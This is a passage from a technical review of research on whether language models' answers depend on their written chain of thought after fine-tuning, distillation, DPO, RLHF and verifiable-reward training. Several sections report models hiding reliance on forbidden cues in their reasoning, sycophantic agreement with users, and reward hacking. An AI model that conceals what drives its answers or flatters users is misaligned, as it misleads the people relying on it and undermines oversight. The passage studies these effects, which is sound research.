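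Cutting off nine of those ten steps would remove almost no information, so the answer would probably stay the same even in a model that used everything it wrote. Part of the measured decline may therefore come from empty reasoning rather than a weaker link between reasoning and answer. The researchers could have separated the two by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same good steps, as Bao and colleagues did with their correct solutions.

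All three models also became less accurate on GSM8K mathematics problems after fine-tuning when they used a chain of thought. One problem asks how many bags of wheat a trader sold if he bought them for $20 each, paid $2 each for transport, sold them for $30 each and made a $400 profit. The original Llama calculated a profit of $8 per bag and answered 50. A fine-tuned version left out the transport cost, got 40, changed this to 29 and then kept repeating the sentence "He must have sold 29 bags".

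### Fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning

If the responses used for fine-tuning include reasoning, the choice of reasoning might matter. Ley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on reasoning chains the models had written themselves. They selected the chains in the same eight ways as in their experiments with worked examples, and scored the results with the same truncation measure.

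Each cell in the table gives accuracy first and the faithfulness score second. "Answers only" means training on correct answers without reasoning.

| Model | Task | No fine-tuning | Answers only | All chains | Most faithful chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AQuA | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | LogiQA | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.43 / 0.51 |
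| GPT-3.5-Turbo | TruthfulQA | 0.64 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.35 | 0.65 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | AQuA | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | LogiQA | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.56 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.27 | 0.55 / 0.31 |

Ley and colleagues report that fine-tuning can make a model reason more faithfully on TruthfulQA, but that accuracy drops by about 20%. For Llama, that drop appears only in comparison with the model trained on correct answers, which scored 0.75. Training on the most faithful chains left accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.55 compared with 0.56 before any fine-tuning. It didn't produce the gain that came from training on correct answers, which is unsurprising because the chains were the model's own and included its mistakes.

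The rise in Llama's faithfulness score, from 0.23 to 0.31, is also uncertain. Eight ways of choosing chains were tested, and only the one that produced this rise differed from the original model on TruthfulQA with a p-value below 0.05.

The best evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen the reasoning path comes from GPT-3.5 on LogiQA. All eight selections raised the score, six of them significantly, and accuracy stayed between 0.43 and 0.49. But training on all the chains gave a score of 0.49, nearly as high as the 0.51 from training on the most faithful ones. Practice at reasoning before answering seems to have mattered more than the quality the researchers selected for. On AQuA, however, no selection made a significant difference for GPT-3.5.

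Llama's largest increase on LogiQA, from 0.41 to 0.65, came from training on answers without any reasoning. This conflicts with both the argument about the loss and the findings of Lobo and colleagues, who had trained a version of the same model on answers to other questions and found that its reasoning steps mattered less.

The difference in measures could explain some of this. Ley and colleagues track the probability of the final answer, so their score rises if the model starts out less certain, even if its most likely answer never changes, whereas Lobo and colleagues record only whether the answer changes. The datasets also differ, and neither experiment shows that answer-only training always shifts a model in the same direction.

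### Distillation and the four causal structures

Distillation gives a model far more reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on text from DeepSeek-R1, and one of these, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, has the same base model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Fu and colleagues found that the distilled model had an average accuracy of 0.84, against 0.76 for the instruction-tuned one, but each had causal chains on three of six tasks.

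| Task | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Multiplication | Causal chain | Full connection |
| MATH500 | Full connection | Causal chain |
| ProofWriter | Causal chain | Full connection |
| FOLIO | Causal chain | Causal chain |
| LogiQA | Full connection | Full connection |

Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation makes no difference at the causal level, but elsewhere in the paper they say it weakens the causal structure. Although the totals are equal, the label changed on four of the six tasks. Some of those labels depend on very small differences. In the distilled model, the planted suggestion had a relative effect of 2.2% on Addition, which was not significant, and 2.3% on Multiplication, which was. Addition is therefore classified as a causal chain and Multiplication as full connection.

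The labels also can't show whether distillation strengthened the reasoning path, because both models had that path on every task. The models differ in the table only in the direct path.

The average effect along that direct path was 5.3% in the instruction-tuned model and 2.5% in the distilled one. The Addition task again accounts for the gap. The suggestion had an effect of 19.7% on the instruction-tuned model's answers in Addition, and the averages without that task are about 2.4% and 2.6%.

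The two smaller distilled models that Fu and colleagues tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also had three causal chains each. Whatever distillation did to the instruction's influence, the reasoning significantly affected the answers of all three distilled models on all six tasks, except for those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LogiQA.

### Irrelevant numbers

DeepSeek's models differ from Alibaba's in more than one way, so Fu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B by distillation and another by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, both on OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions.

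They tested both on MATH500 and on a version of it with one or two irrelevant conditions in each problem, which they call MATH500-Noop. One problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version adds "given that a = 7 and b = −5", although neither letter appears in the function. They measured the harm as a share of the original accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy on MATH500 − accuracy on MATH500-Noop) / accuracy on MATH500

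The distilled copy did better on the original problems but worse on the altered ones. Fu and colleagues infer that the gains from distillation come largely from spurious features, which are patterns that occur with the right answer in the training data but don't determine it.

That result is evidence about robustness, and only indirectly about whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. Adding irrelevant numbers changes the question, and the model can write different steps in response. It might write 7 and −5 into its working, calculate with them and report the wrong result, in which case its answer would depend entirely on its steps. To compare how much the two copies rely on their steps, researchers would need to edit the steps of both. The two copies also learned from somewhat different material, since only distillation trains a model to imitate the written solutions.

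### Answers before and after the reasoning

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a large difference where Fu and colleagues had found almost none. Lewis-Lim's team compared three instruction-tuned models, three distilled models and two models trained to reason with reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B). All the questions were multiple choice, and most were of types where earlier research had found that a chain of thought helped little, such as common-sense questions and parts of the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

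In one study, models gave an answer before any reasoning, again after each step, and at the end. The first and last answers differed in 65% of cases for the distilled models, 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the models trained with reinforcement learning.

The next table shows accuracy before and after reasoning for the three 32-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5. CSQA consists of common-sense questions, MuSR of puzzles set in short stories, and GPQA of hard science questions.

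| Task | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 87% → 86% | 19% → 86% | 84% → 87% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 58% → 56% | 22% → 89% | 61% → 75% |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34% → 36% | 37% → 80% | 40% → 93% |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 86% → 86% | 85% → 90% |
| GPQA | 36% → 47% | 38% → 61% | 40% → 64% |

On CSQA, the distilled model did no better than random guessing among five options before it reasoned, but matched the instruction-tuned model afterwards. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their chains of thought, while for instruction-tuned models the chain often only justifies an answer they already have.

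The 65% figure partly reflects how inaccurate the distilled models' first answers were. A random first guess among five options would differ from the final answer 80% of the time, regardless of the reasoning in between. The 19% on CSQA probably arose because training on responses that always open with a long exploratory passage left the distilled model poor at answering some questions immediately. A lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the same model got 86% on LSAT reading comprehension without reasoning, and its instruction-tuned relative got 87% on both tasks.

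This is still a real effect of the training, because a model that has no answer ready can't be writing reasoning to defend one. But it doesn't show which part of the reasoning matters. Lewis-Lim and colleagues observed that the distilled models' confidence in their final answer often jumped near the end of the chain, frequently at the last step, and took this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary. The last step often states the answer, though, and a model that merely copied it would show the same jump. Deleting every step except the last would distinguish between the two explanations.

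In the instruction-tuned models, confidence mostly stayed flat throughout the reasoning, except on difficult questions such as GPQA's. QwQ-32B's confidence sometimes shifted even when its answer did not change, while Qwen3-32B's was often flat. When the models trained with reinforcement learning changed their answers, they corrected a mistake more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues offer two reasons why distilled models might differ. These models learned from worked procedures, which they may apply to a wider range of questions. They also had no RLHF after distillation, so they were under less pressure to write reasoning that people like. The experiment doesn't test either idea.

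### Why the two comparisons disagree

Fu and colleagues counted how many correct answers stayed correct when the reasoning was corrupted, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the final answer with one given before any reasoning. An instruction-tuned model that can answer a common-sense question without reasoning will rarely change its answer afterward, so it scores low on the second measure. It might still follow an error inserted into its reasoning.

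Fu and colleagues' edits may also understate how much distilled models use their reasoning. Each edit corrupted either the exploratory passage or the orderly steps, never both. If both contain the result, the model can recover it from the intact part. Lewis-Lim and colleagues removed both sources by having the model answer without any reasoning.

How much a distilled model differs from an instruction-tuned one also depends on the task. Fu and colleagues used arithmetic, mathematics problems and formal logic, where instruction-tuned models also need their written steps. They often don't need them on common-sense questions, so a distilled model that relies on its steps can differ more there.

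The results suggest that distillation makes a model rely more on writing out its reasoning before it answers, at least on questions that related models could answer directly. They don't show that distillation makes the model more sensitive to errors in that reasoning, or better at ignoring a misleading prompt.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues illustrate the last point with a test that used misleading cues. They added a line to the question saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or placed that option in a block of data that looked like an answer key. Among cases where the model switched to the suggested option, they scored how often its reasoning disclosed the cue's influence, correcting for answers that would have switched by chance. A score of 1 means it always did.

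| Model | CSQA, answer key | CSQA, professor | GPQA, answer key | GPQA, professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The distilled models' reasoning mentioned the cue's influence more often than the instruction-tuned model's did, but the smaller distilled model almost never mentioned the answer key. The probability it gave to the suggested option still rose as its reasoning went on. The cue had shaped the steps, which led to the answer without naming the cue, much as in Macar and colleagues' experiment with hidden hints.

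The models trained with reinforcement learning assigned the suggested option a high probability before the first reasoning step and continued to do so throughout, even when they openly credited the cue in their reasoning. The written reasoning therefore apparently had little effect on the answer. This shows that a training method can make models disclose more of what influences their answers without making those answers depend more on the written reasoning, or the reverse.

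### Training on wrong or disordered steps

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning on written reasoning teaches a model the structure of the steps more than their content. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on long chains of thought and varied the training data. Training on chains that ended in wrong answers reduced accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on fully correct ones. Removing typical reasoning words also had little effect, but shuffling or deleting steps lowered accuracy significantly.

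Yu and colleagues describe several similar later results. In one, ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve a model's reasoning substantially. In another, reasoning chains that a language model had paraphrased, errors included, could be better training material than handwritten chains, perhaps because their style was closer to the student model's own. In a third, training on incorrect reasoning could improve performance even on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

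These findings resemble the earlier ones on worked examples with invalid logic. In both cases the model seems to learn procedures such as working in order, checking and backtracking, and to carry them out with knowledge it already has. Yu and colleagues also report contrary evidence, including that models trained on chains of thought can combine simple skills to solve problems they have not seen. They caution that much of this research is correlational. For example, longer chains also tend to have a different structure and come from a different teacher.

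*State over Tokens* suggests another way to read such results, in which the written tokens carry the state of a computation from one generation step to the next, whatever the words mean to an English reader. If so, training on a chain that looks wrong to a person might still teach a model to carry intermediate results forward. The harm done by shuffling is consistent with this view, since disorder would disrupt the stored state, but it is equally consistent with the simpler idea that models learn logical order from ordinary prose.

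The loss suggests that training on wrong chains could strengthen the reasoning path, although accuracy alone can't show whether the path changes. Usually the question and the steps in a training example support the same answer. When a chain goes wrong and ends in the corresponding wrong answer, the question still supports the right answer, but the steps support the wrong one, which is the target. In the yes-or-no example, the probability of that target is 1 / (1 + e^−(s − q)). The model that relies on the question (q = 2, s = 1) gives it 27%, for an answer term of 1.31, while the model that relies on the steps (q = 0, s = 3) gives it 95%, for an answer term of 0.05.

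Taking the shortcut on such examples raises the loss, so training should push the model to rely on its written steps. Training on wrong steps followed by the right answer would have the opposite effect, because the model could lower the loss only by ignoring the steps.

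## What training on human preferences rewards

Supervised fine-tuning makes a given response more probable, while preference training compares responses and makes the ones that people rate highly more probable. How preference training affects the link between the written reasoning and the answer depends on what the raters can see and what the training objective measures.

### The two objectives

In RLHF, the reward model gives each response a score, r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer the first response:

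P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means 73%. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

E[r(Z, X, Y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Z is the whole prompt, including the question, X is the chain of thought, and Y is the answer. E[r] is the average score of the model's own responses. KL is the divergence between the model in training, p, and the starting model, p₀. It is the average of log [p(X, Y | Z) / p₀(X, Y | Z)] over the model's own responses. It is zero if the model has not changed, and grows as the model favours text that the starting model would rarely write. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

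Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem, which multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score:

p*(X, Y | Z) = p₀(X, Y | Z) × e^(r/β) / C(Z)

C(Z) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (They put 1/β where this formula has β, so a larger β in their paper means stronger pressure to raise the score.)

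DPO turns this solution around. Solving for the score gives r = β log(p*/p₀) + β log C(Z). The constant is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO can then fit the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons without a separate reward model:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (L_preferred − L_rejected))

L is log [p(X, Y | Z) / p₀(X, Y | Z)], which measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. The loss falls when L rises for the preferred response or drops for the rejected one. L also splits into two parts:

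L = log [p(X | Z) / p₀(X | Z)] + log [p(Y | Z, X) / p₀(Y | Z, X)]

The loss depends only on the sum of two parts, one for the reasoning steps and one for the answer that follows them, so equal improvements in either part change the loss by the same amount.

A researcher can test whether the answer depends on the steps by comparing p(Y | Z, X) with p(Y | Z, X′), where X′ is an altered version of the steps X. Neither objective includes X′, because in both, each answer follows only the steps that came with it.

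### A good explanation that the answer didn't need

Suppose two models receive the triangle question with legs of 5 and 12. One has memorised the answer, 30. It writes a clear derivation using Pythagoras's theorem, but would still answer 30 if someone changed the hypotenuse in its text from 13 to 16. The other writes "25 + 144 = 169, so 13. Total 30." It takes its answer from those steps, so it would answer 33 after the same change.

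A rater comparing a clear derivation with a terse one will probably prefer the clear one, even if the model wrote it to accompany a memorised answer. If a reward model gives the clear derivation 3 points and the terse one 2, the response with the memorised answer wins, with no penalty for memorisation.

If we train a third model on this pair using DPO with β = 0.1, both values of L start at zero and the loss starts at 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the clear steps by 6 and lowers that of the terse steps by 4, the difference between the two values of L is 10, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 10) = 0.31. The model has learned a writing style without changing how it gets from the steps to the answer.

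The answer can contribute little on the preferred side. If the starting model already gave 30 a probability of 95% after the clear steps, that part of L can rise by at most log(1/0.95) = 0.05. The rejected side has no such limit, and the loss also falls if the model becomes less likely to answer 30 after the terse steps, even though 30 is right and follows from them. This could be one reason the Mistral DPO checkpoint made less use of flawless solutions than the base model did.

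Training on human preferences may indirectly encourage a model to base its answer on its written reasoning, because raters are likely to mark down a response whose answer contradicts its steps. But a model can also avoid contradictions by choosing the answer first and writing steps to match.

### Reasoning that pleases the reward model

If a prompt forbids a shortcut, a model can earn a high score by taking it without saying so. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) used two tasks to test whether preference training encourages this.

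In the Math Book task, the prompt contains an algebra question from AQuA and a block of solved problems that includes the solution to that question. The prompt tells the model not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone with a particular profession, such as a toolmaker, and the prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To measure how much the model relies on these cues, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

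Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already used the forbidden solutions before any further training. Its accuracy was 18.1 points higher when the solution was present, but the share of responses that mentioned using it was only 1.6 points higher.

For the DPO training, the model wrote ten responses to each question, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gives the right (or stereotypical) answer only when the cue is present and its reasoning doesn't acknowledge the cue.

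| Model | Math Book, one response | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, one response | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO, 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| DPO, 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO, 27B reward model with disclaimers | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

DPO raised the percentage in six of eight comparisons. On BiasQA the direction depended on the reward model.

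The last row tests the hypothesis that the reward model can't detect what the language model used to reach its answer. Whenever removing the cue changed a right or stereotypical answer, the researchers added a sentence to the response saying that the language model had used the cue, so that the reward model could penalise it. This cut unfaithful explanations by about half on BiasQA but made little difference on Math Book, so the reward model's lack of information can't be the whole explanation there.

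Ferreira and colleagues also used the 27B reward model to pick the best of several responses, with no training. Going from one response to sixteen raised Math Book accuracy on prompts with the solution from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy must have risen even more on prompts without the solution, because the gap between the two narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Most of the gain therefore came from picking better answers, whether or not there was a solution to copy, although Ferreira and colleagues present the result as growing potential for deception.

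These experiments change the prompt but not the reasoning steps, so they don't show that the steps lost influence over the answer. A model can copy a forbidden solution into its reasoning and then take its answer from there, in which case the steps still cause the answer. The results are, however, good evidence that preference training can reward concealment.

### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

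Raters can also judge each step separately. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this with feedback on final answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. For outcome feedback, a program checked the final answer. Step feedback came from solutions written by people and from annotators who marked the first major mistake in the model's own solutions. Every later step, including the final answer, counted as incorrect.

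Outcome feedback fully rewards a right answer that follows a faulty step, so a model gains if it can ignore its own mistakes. Step feedback removes that incentive by giving such an answer no reward. But step feedback also gives no reward when the model follows a mistake through to the wrong answer, so it still doesn't directly reward the model for using its steps.

In the next table, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and selected one by majority vote or using a reward model. The last column gives the share of correct answers whose solutions contained at least one faulty step.

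| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
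| SFT, then reinforcement learning with step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on human solutions and training on final answers produced almost the same number of wrong answers, but training on final answers led to more faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer. The size of that difference is uncertain because annotators checked 200 right-answer solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% of right-answer solutions counted as faulty would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

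The outcome reward model was trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its predictions agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time and with labels based on the final answer 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

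An answer may still depend on reasoning that counts as faulty, as one of their examples shows. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It calculated 3 × 2 = 6, wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. The solution counts as faulty because the quoted sentence makes no sense, but the calculations lead to the answer, and changing the 6 might well have changed the 12. Feedback on steps can make reasoning more correct and easier to follow without changing how much the answer depends on it.

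### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer responses that agree with them. A model trained on such preferences might adopt an opinion stated in the prompt regardless of its reasoning steps, which would strengthen the direct path from instruction to answer. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

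The researchers also tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It rated a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the persuasive responses, because the researchers had picked them from 4,096 attempts using a similar preference model, while the corrections gave no explanation. The model usually rated corrections that explained the error higher than the persuasive response, but it still favored the persuasive response 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

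Optimizing against that preference model had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to select the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the selected responses repeated such mistakes less often and were less influenced by a user's suggested answer. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

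Shapira and colleagues work out when optimisation makes agreement more common. Let a be the share of the starting model's responses that endorse a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those responses and m₀ the average over the rest. Then

change in a = a × (1 − a) × (m₁ − m₀) / C

where C = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀. Suppose the model endorses the false belief 20% of the time, with m₁ = 1.5 and m₀ = 1. Training raises the share to 27%. With the same rewards, a model that starts at 1% only reaches 1.5%. The exponential also gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few very highly rated agreeable responses can raise the share even if corrections score better on average.

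It is less clear how often human data rewards misplaced agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets for how strongly they validated the user's claim. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties in validation were the most common result in all three datasets.

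Much of this agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, the gap was 15.1 points for valid claims about the user's own actions and work, and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The gap for invalid claims of that kind was larger in Chatbot Arena, at 23.4 points. A reward model trained on mostly valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the human preferences in these datasets.

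The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge in place of human raters, using an online method that compares several of the model's own responses to each prompt. The judge's instructions either emphasised a value, such as supportiveness or empathy, or prioritised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions emphasised the value and 36.9% when they prioritised its opposite. Emphasising the value produced the higher rate for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen those values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Another 20 values, picked at random, had effects in both directions.

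A model can agree with users more often without a stronger direct path from prompt to answer. Suppose the user adds "I think it's 33" to the triangle question. The model could write the correct hypotenuse, 13, and still answer 33, which would be a direct effect of the prompt. Or it could write 16 for the hypotenuse and add the sides to get 33. A rater who likes both agreement and coherence would prefer the second response, in which the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. Macar and colleagues found this kind of influence in their experiment with hidden hints.

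By planting a suggestion, Bao and colleagues measured only its direct effect on the answer. In the Mistral models, that effect became smaller on average after DPO, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. To find out whether preference training moves a suggestion's influence into the steps, researchers would need to include the suggestion while the model writes its steps, remove it before the model answers, and compare checkpoints from before and after training.

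### Irrelevant wording

Bao and colleagues link the weaker direct path after DPO to people's preference for answers that don't depend on irrelevant features of the prompt. Training on this preference could make a model less sensitive to paraphrases and planted remarks.

But raters can't see this sensitivity directly, because they compare two responses to the same prompt and don't know how the model would have answered if the prompt had been worded differently. The objectives include neither the altered prompt, Z′, nor the altered steps, X′. Raters can still penalise a wrong answer caused by irrelevant wording. Over many prompts, this might reduce the influence of the wording, provided that the raters recognise the answers as wrong.

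In BiasQA, the profession in the sentence is irrelevant to the right pronoun, and the prompt warns against using it. Yet DPO widened the gap between prompts with and without the cue in seven of eight comparisons across the two tasks, including at least three of the four on BiasQA. Selecting responses with the 27B reward model also raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. That reward model apparently favoured stereotypical answers, so optimising for its scores increased the profession's influence on the answer.

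### What the penalty preserves

The divergence penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so it might also preserve whatever dependence on the steps was there before. In the exact solution, this is partly true. Suppose the score is the sum of one part for the steps and another, b(Y), for the answer. The part for the steps then cancels out of the answer's conditional probability:

p*(Y | Z, X) ∝ p₀(Y | Z, X) × e^(b(Y)/β)

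Training multiplies the odds between two answers by the same factor, whatever steps come before them. In the earlier yes-or-no example, suppose the right answer scores 0.2 points more than the wrong one and β = 0.1. Training then adds 0.2/0.1 = 2 to q, the evidence from the question, and does not change s, the evidence from the steps. This turns the untrained model into the model that learned from the question, which usually answers correctly even after misleading steps.

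The average treatment effect would therefore shrink, making the reasoning steps seem to influence the answer less, even though they influence it as much as before. This doesn't explain the Mistral results, because accuracy should then have risen as the effect shrank, but average accuracy fell after DPO.

Real training only approximates the exact solution. The penalty is an average over responses that the model writes itself, and these rarely contain random digits or sudden negations. The model's behaviour after such edits could therefore change a great deal with almost no effect on the penalty. If raters reward agreement between the steps and the answer, the score is no longer a simple sum, and s can change too.

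### DPO results under the name of RLHF

Most of the causal evidence that researchers label RLHF comes from DPO, including Bao and colleagues' Mistral results and Ferreira and colleagues' training experiments.

Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of an assistant trained with RLHF, but they didn't run the same tests on the model before RLHF, so their results can't show what RLHF changed. They used a pretrained model only to write the inserted mistakes and didn't test its own reasoning. Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during online reinforcement learning, but didn't edit any reasoning steps.

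Online reinforcement learning and DPO could differ in how strongly they tie a model's answer to its written reasoning. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps, answers after them and receives a score for the result. If the reward model penalises contradictions, the model is trained to keep its answer consistent with the steps it actually writes, including faulty ones. DPO uses a fixed set of responses, which other models may have written. But Ferreira and colleagues raise the possibility that online feedback could make reward hacking worse.

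The preference data may also matter more than the method. Zahraei and colleagues found that after DPO, models often misreport documents they disagree with, and suggested that the training pairs mark faithful summaries of such documents as the worse response. When they scored pairs of summaries with the Tülu 3 reward model, the faithful summary scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety-related topics, where models misreported most. A second way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result. They note that separating the effect of the method from that of the preference signal would require matched models trained with several algorithms on identical data.

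## Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers

Preference training can reward a well-written derivation whether or not the answer depended on it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the final answer, giving 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Automatic checks can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, so developers often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification and rules about format, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

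### A group of eight responses

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and most of the experiments below use this method or a close variant. The model writes several responses to one question, and the method compares each response with the rest of the group. Some other methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula:

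advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers the triangle question eight times and gets the right answer, 30, twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The two kinds of response then have these advantages:

- Right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73
- Wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The next table shows how the advantages depend on the number of right answers.

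| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If one of the two successful responses gives the hypotenuse as 16 and still answers 30, training makes both the 16 and the 30 more likely.

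### When better steps earn more reward

Over many groups, such accidents may average out. Wen and colleagues analyse the average case with three quantities: p is the share of responses with sound reasoning, α is the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β is the chance of a right answer after unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

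unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, sound reasoning has an average advantage of 0.61 and unsound reasoning −0.61, so training favours sound reasoning. But suppose the model works out the answer directly from the question and is right 60% of the time whatever it writes. Then α equals β, both averages are zero, and the reward gives no reason to prefer sound steps.

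For a single question, α − β is a causal effect. All eight responses start from the same prompt, so if some chains of thought lead to the right answer more often than others, the difference must come from the text of those chains. RLVR can therefore improve the reasoning only if the reasoning path already exists.

It is less clear whether training then strengthens that path. Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall, but the reward also favours a higher β, because right answers after unsound steps receive full reward. Reward is highest when the model is always right, and α − β is then zero. The model could reach that point by learning to answer from the question alone, or by correcting its mistakes before it answers.

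Their experiments test whether the reasoning is sound, not whether the answer depends on it. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. When only the final answer had to be right, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When a judge model also had to find the reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead. They also trained a model themselves, and its reasoning was sound more often from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, it gave almost no wrong answers to most questions, but many of its right answers to easy questions still followed flawed reasoning. With so few wrong answers to compare against, the reward could do little more to remove those flaws.

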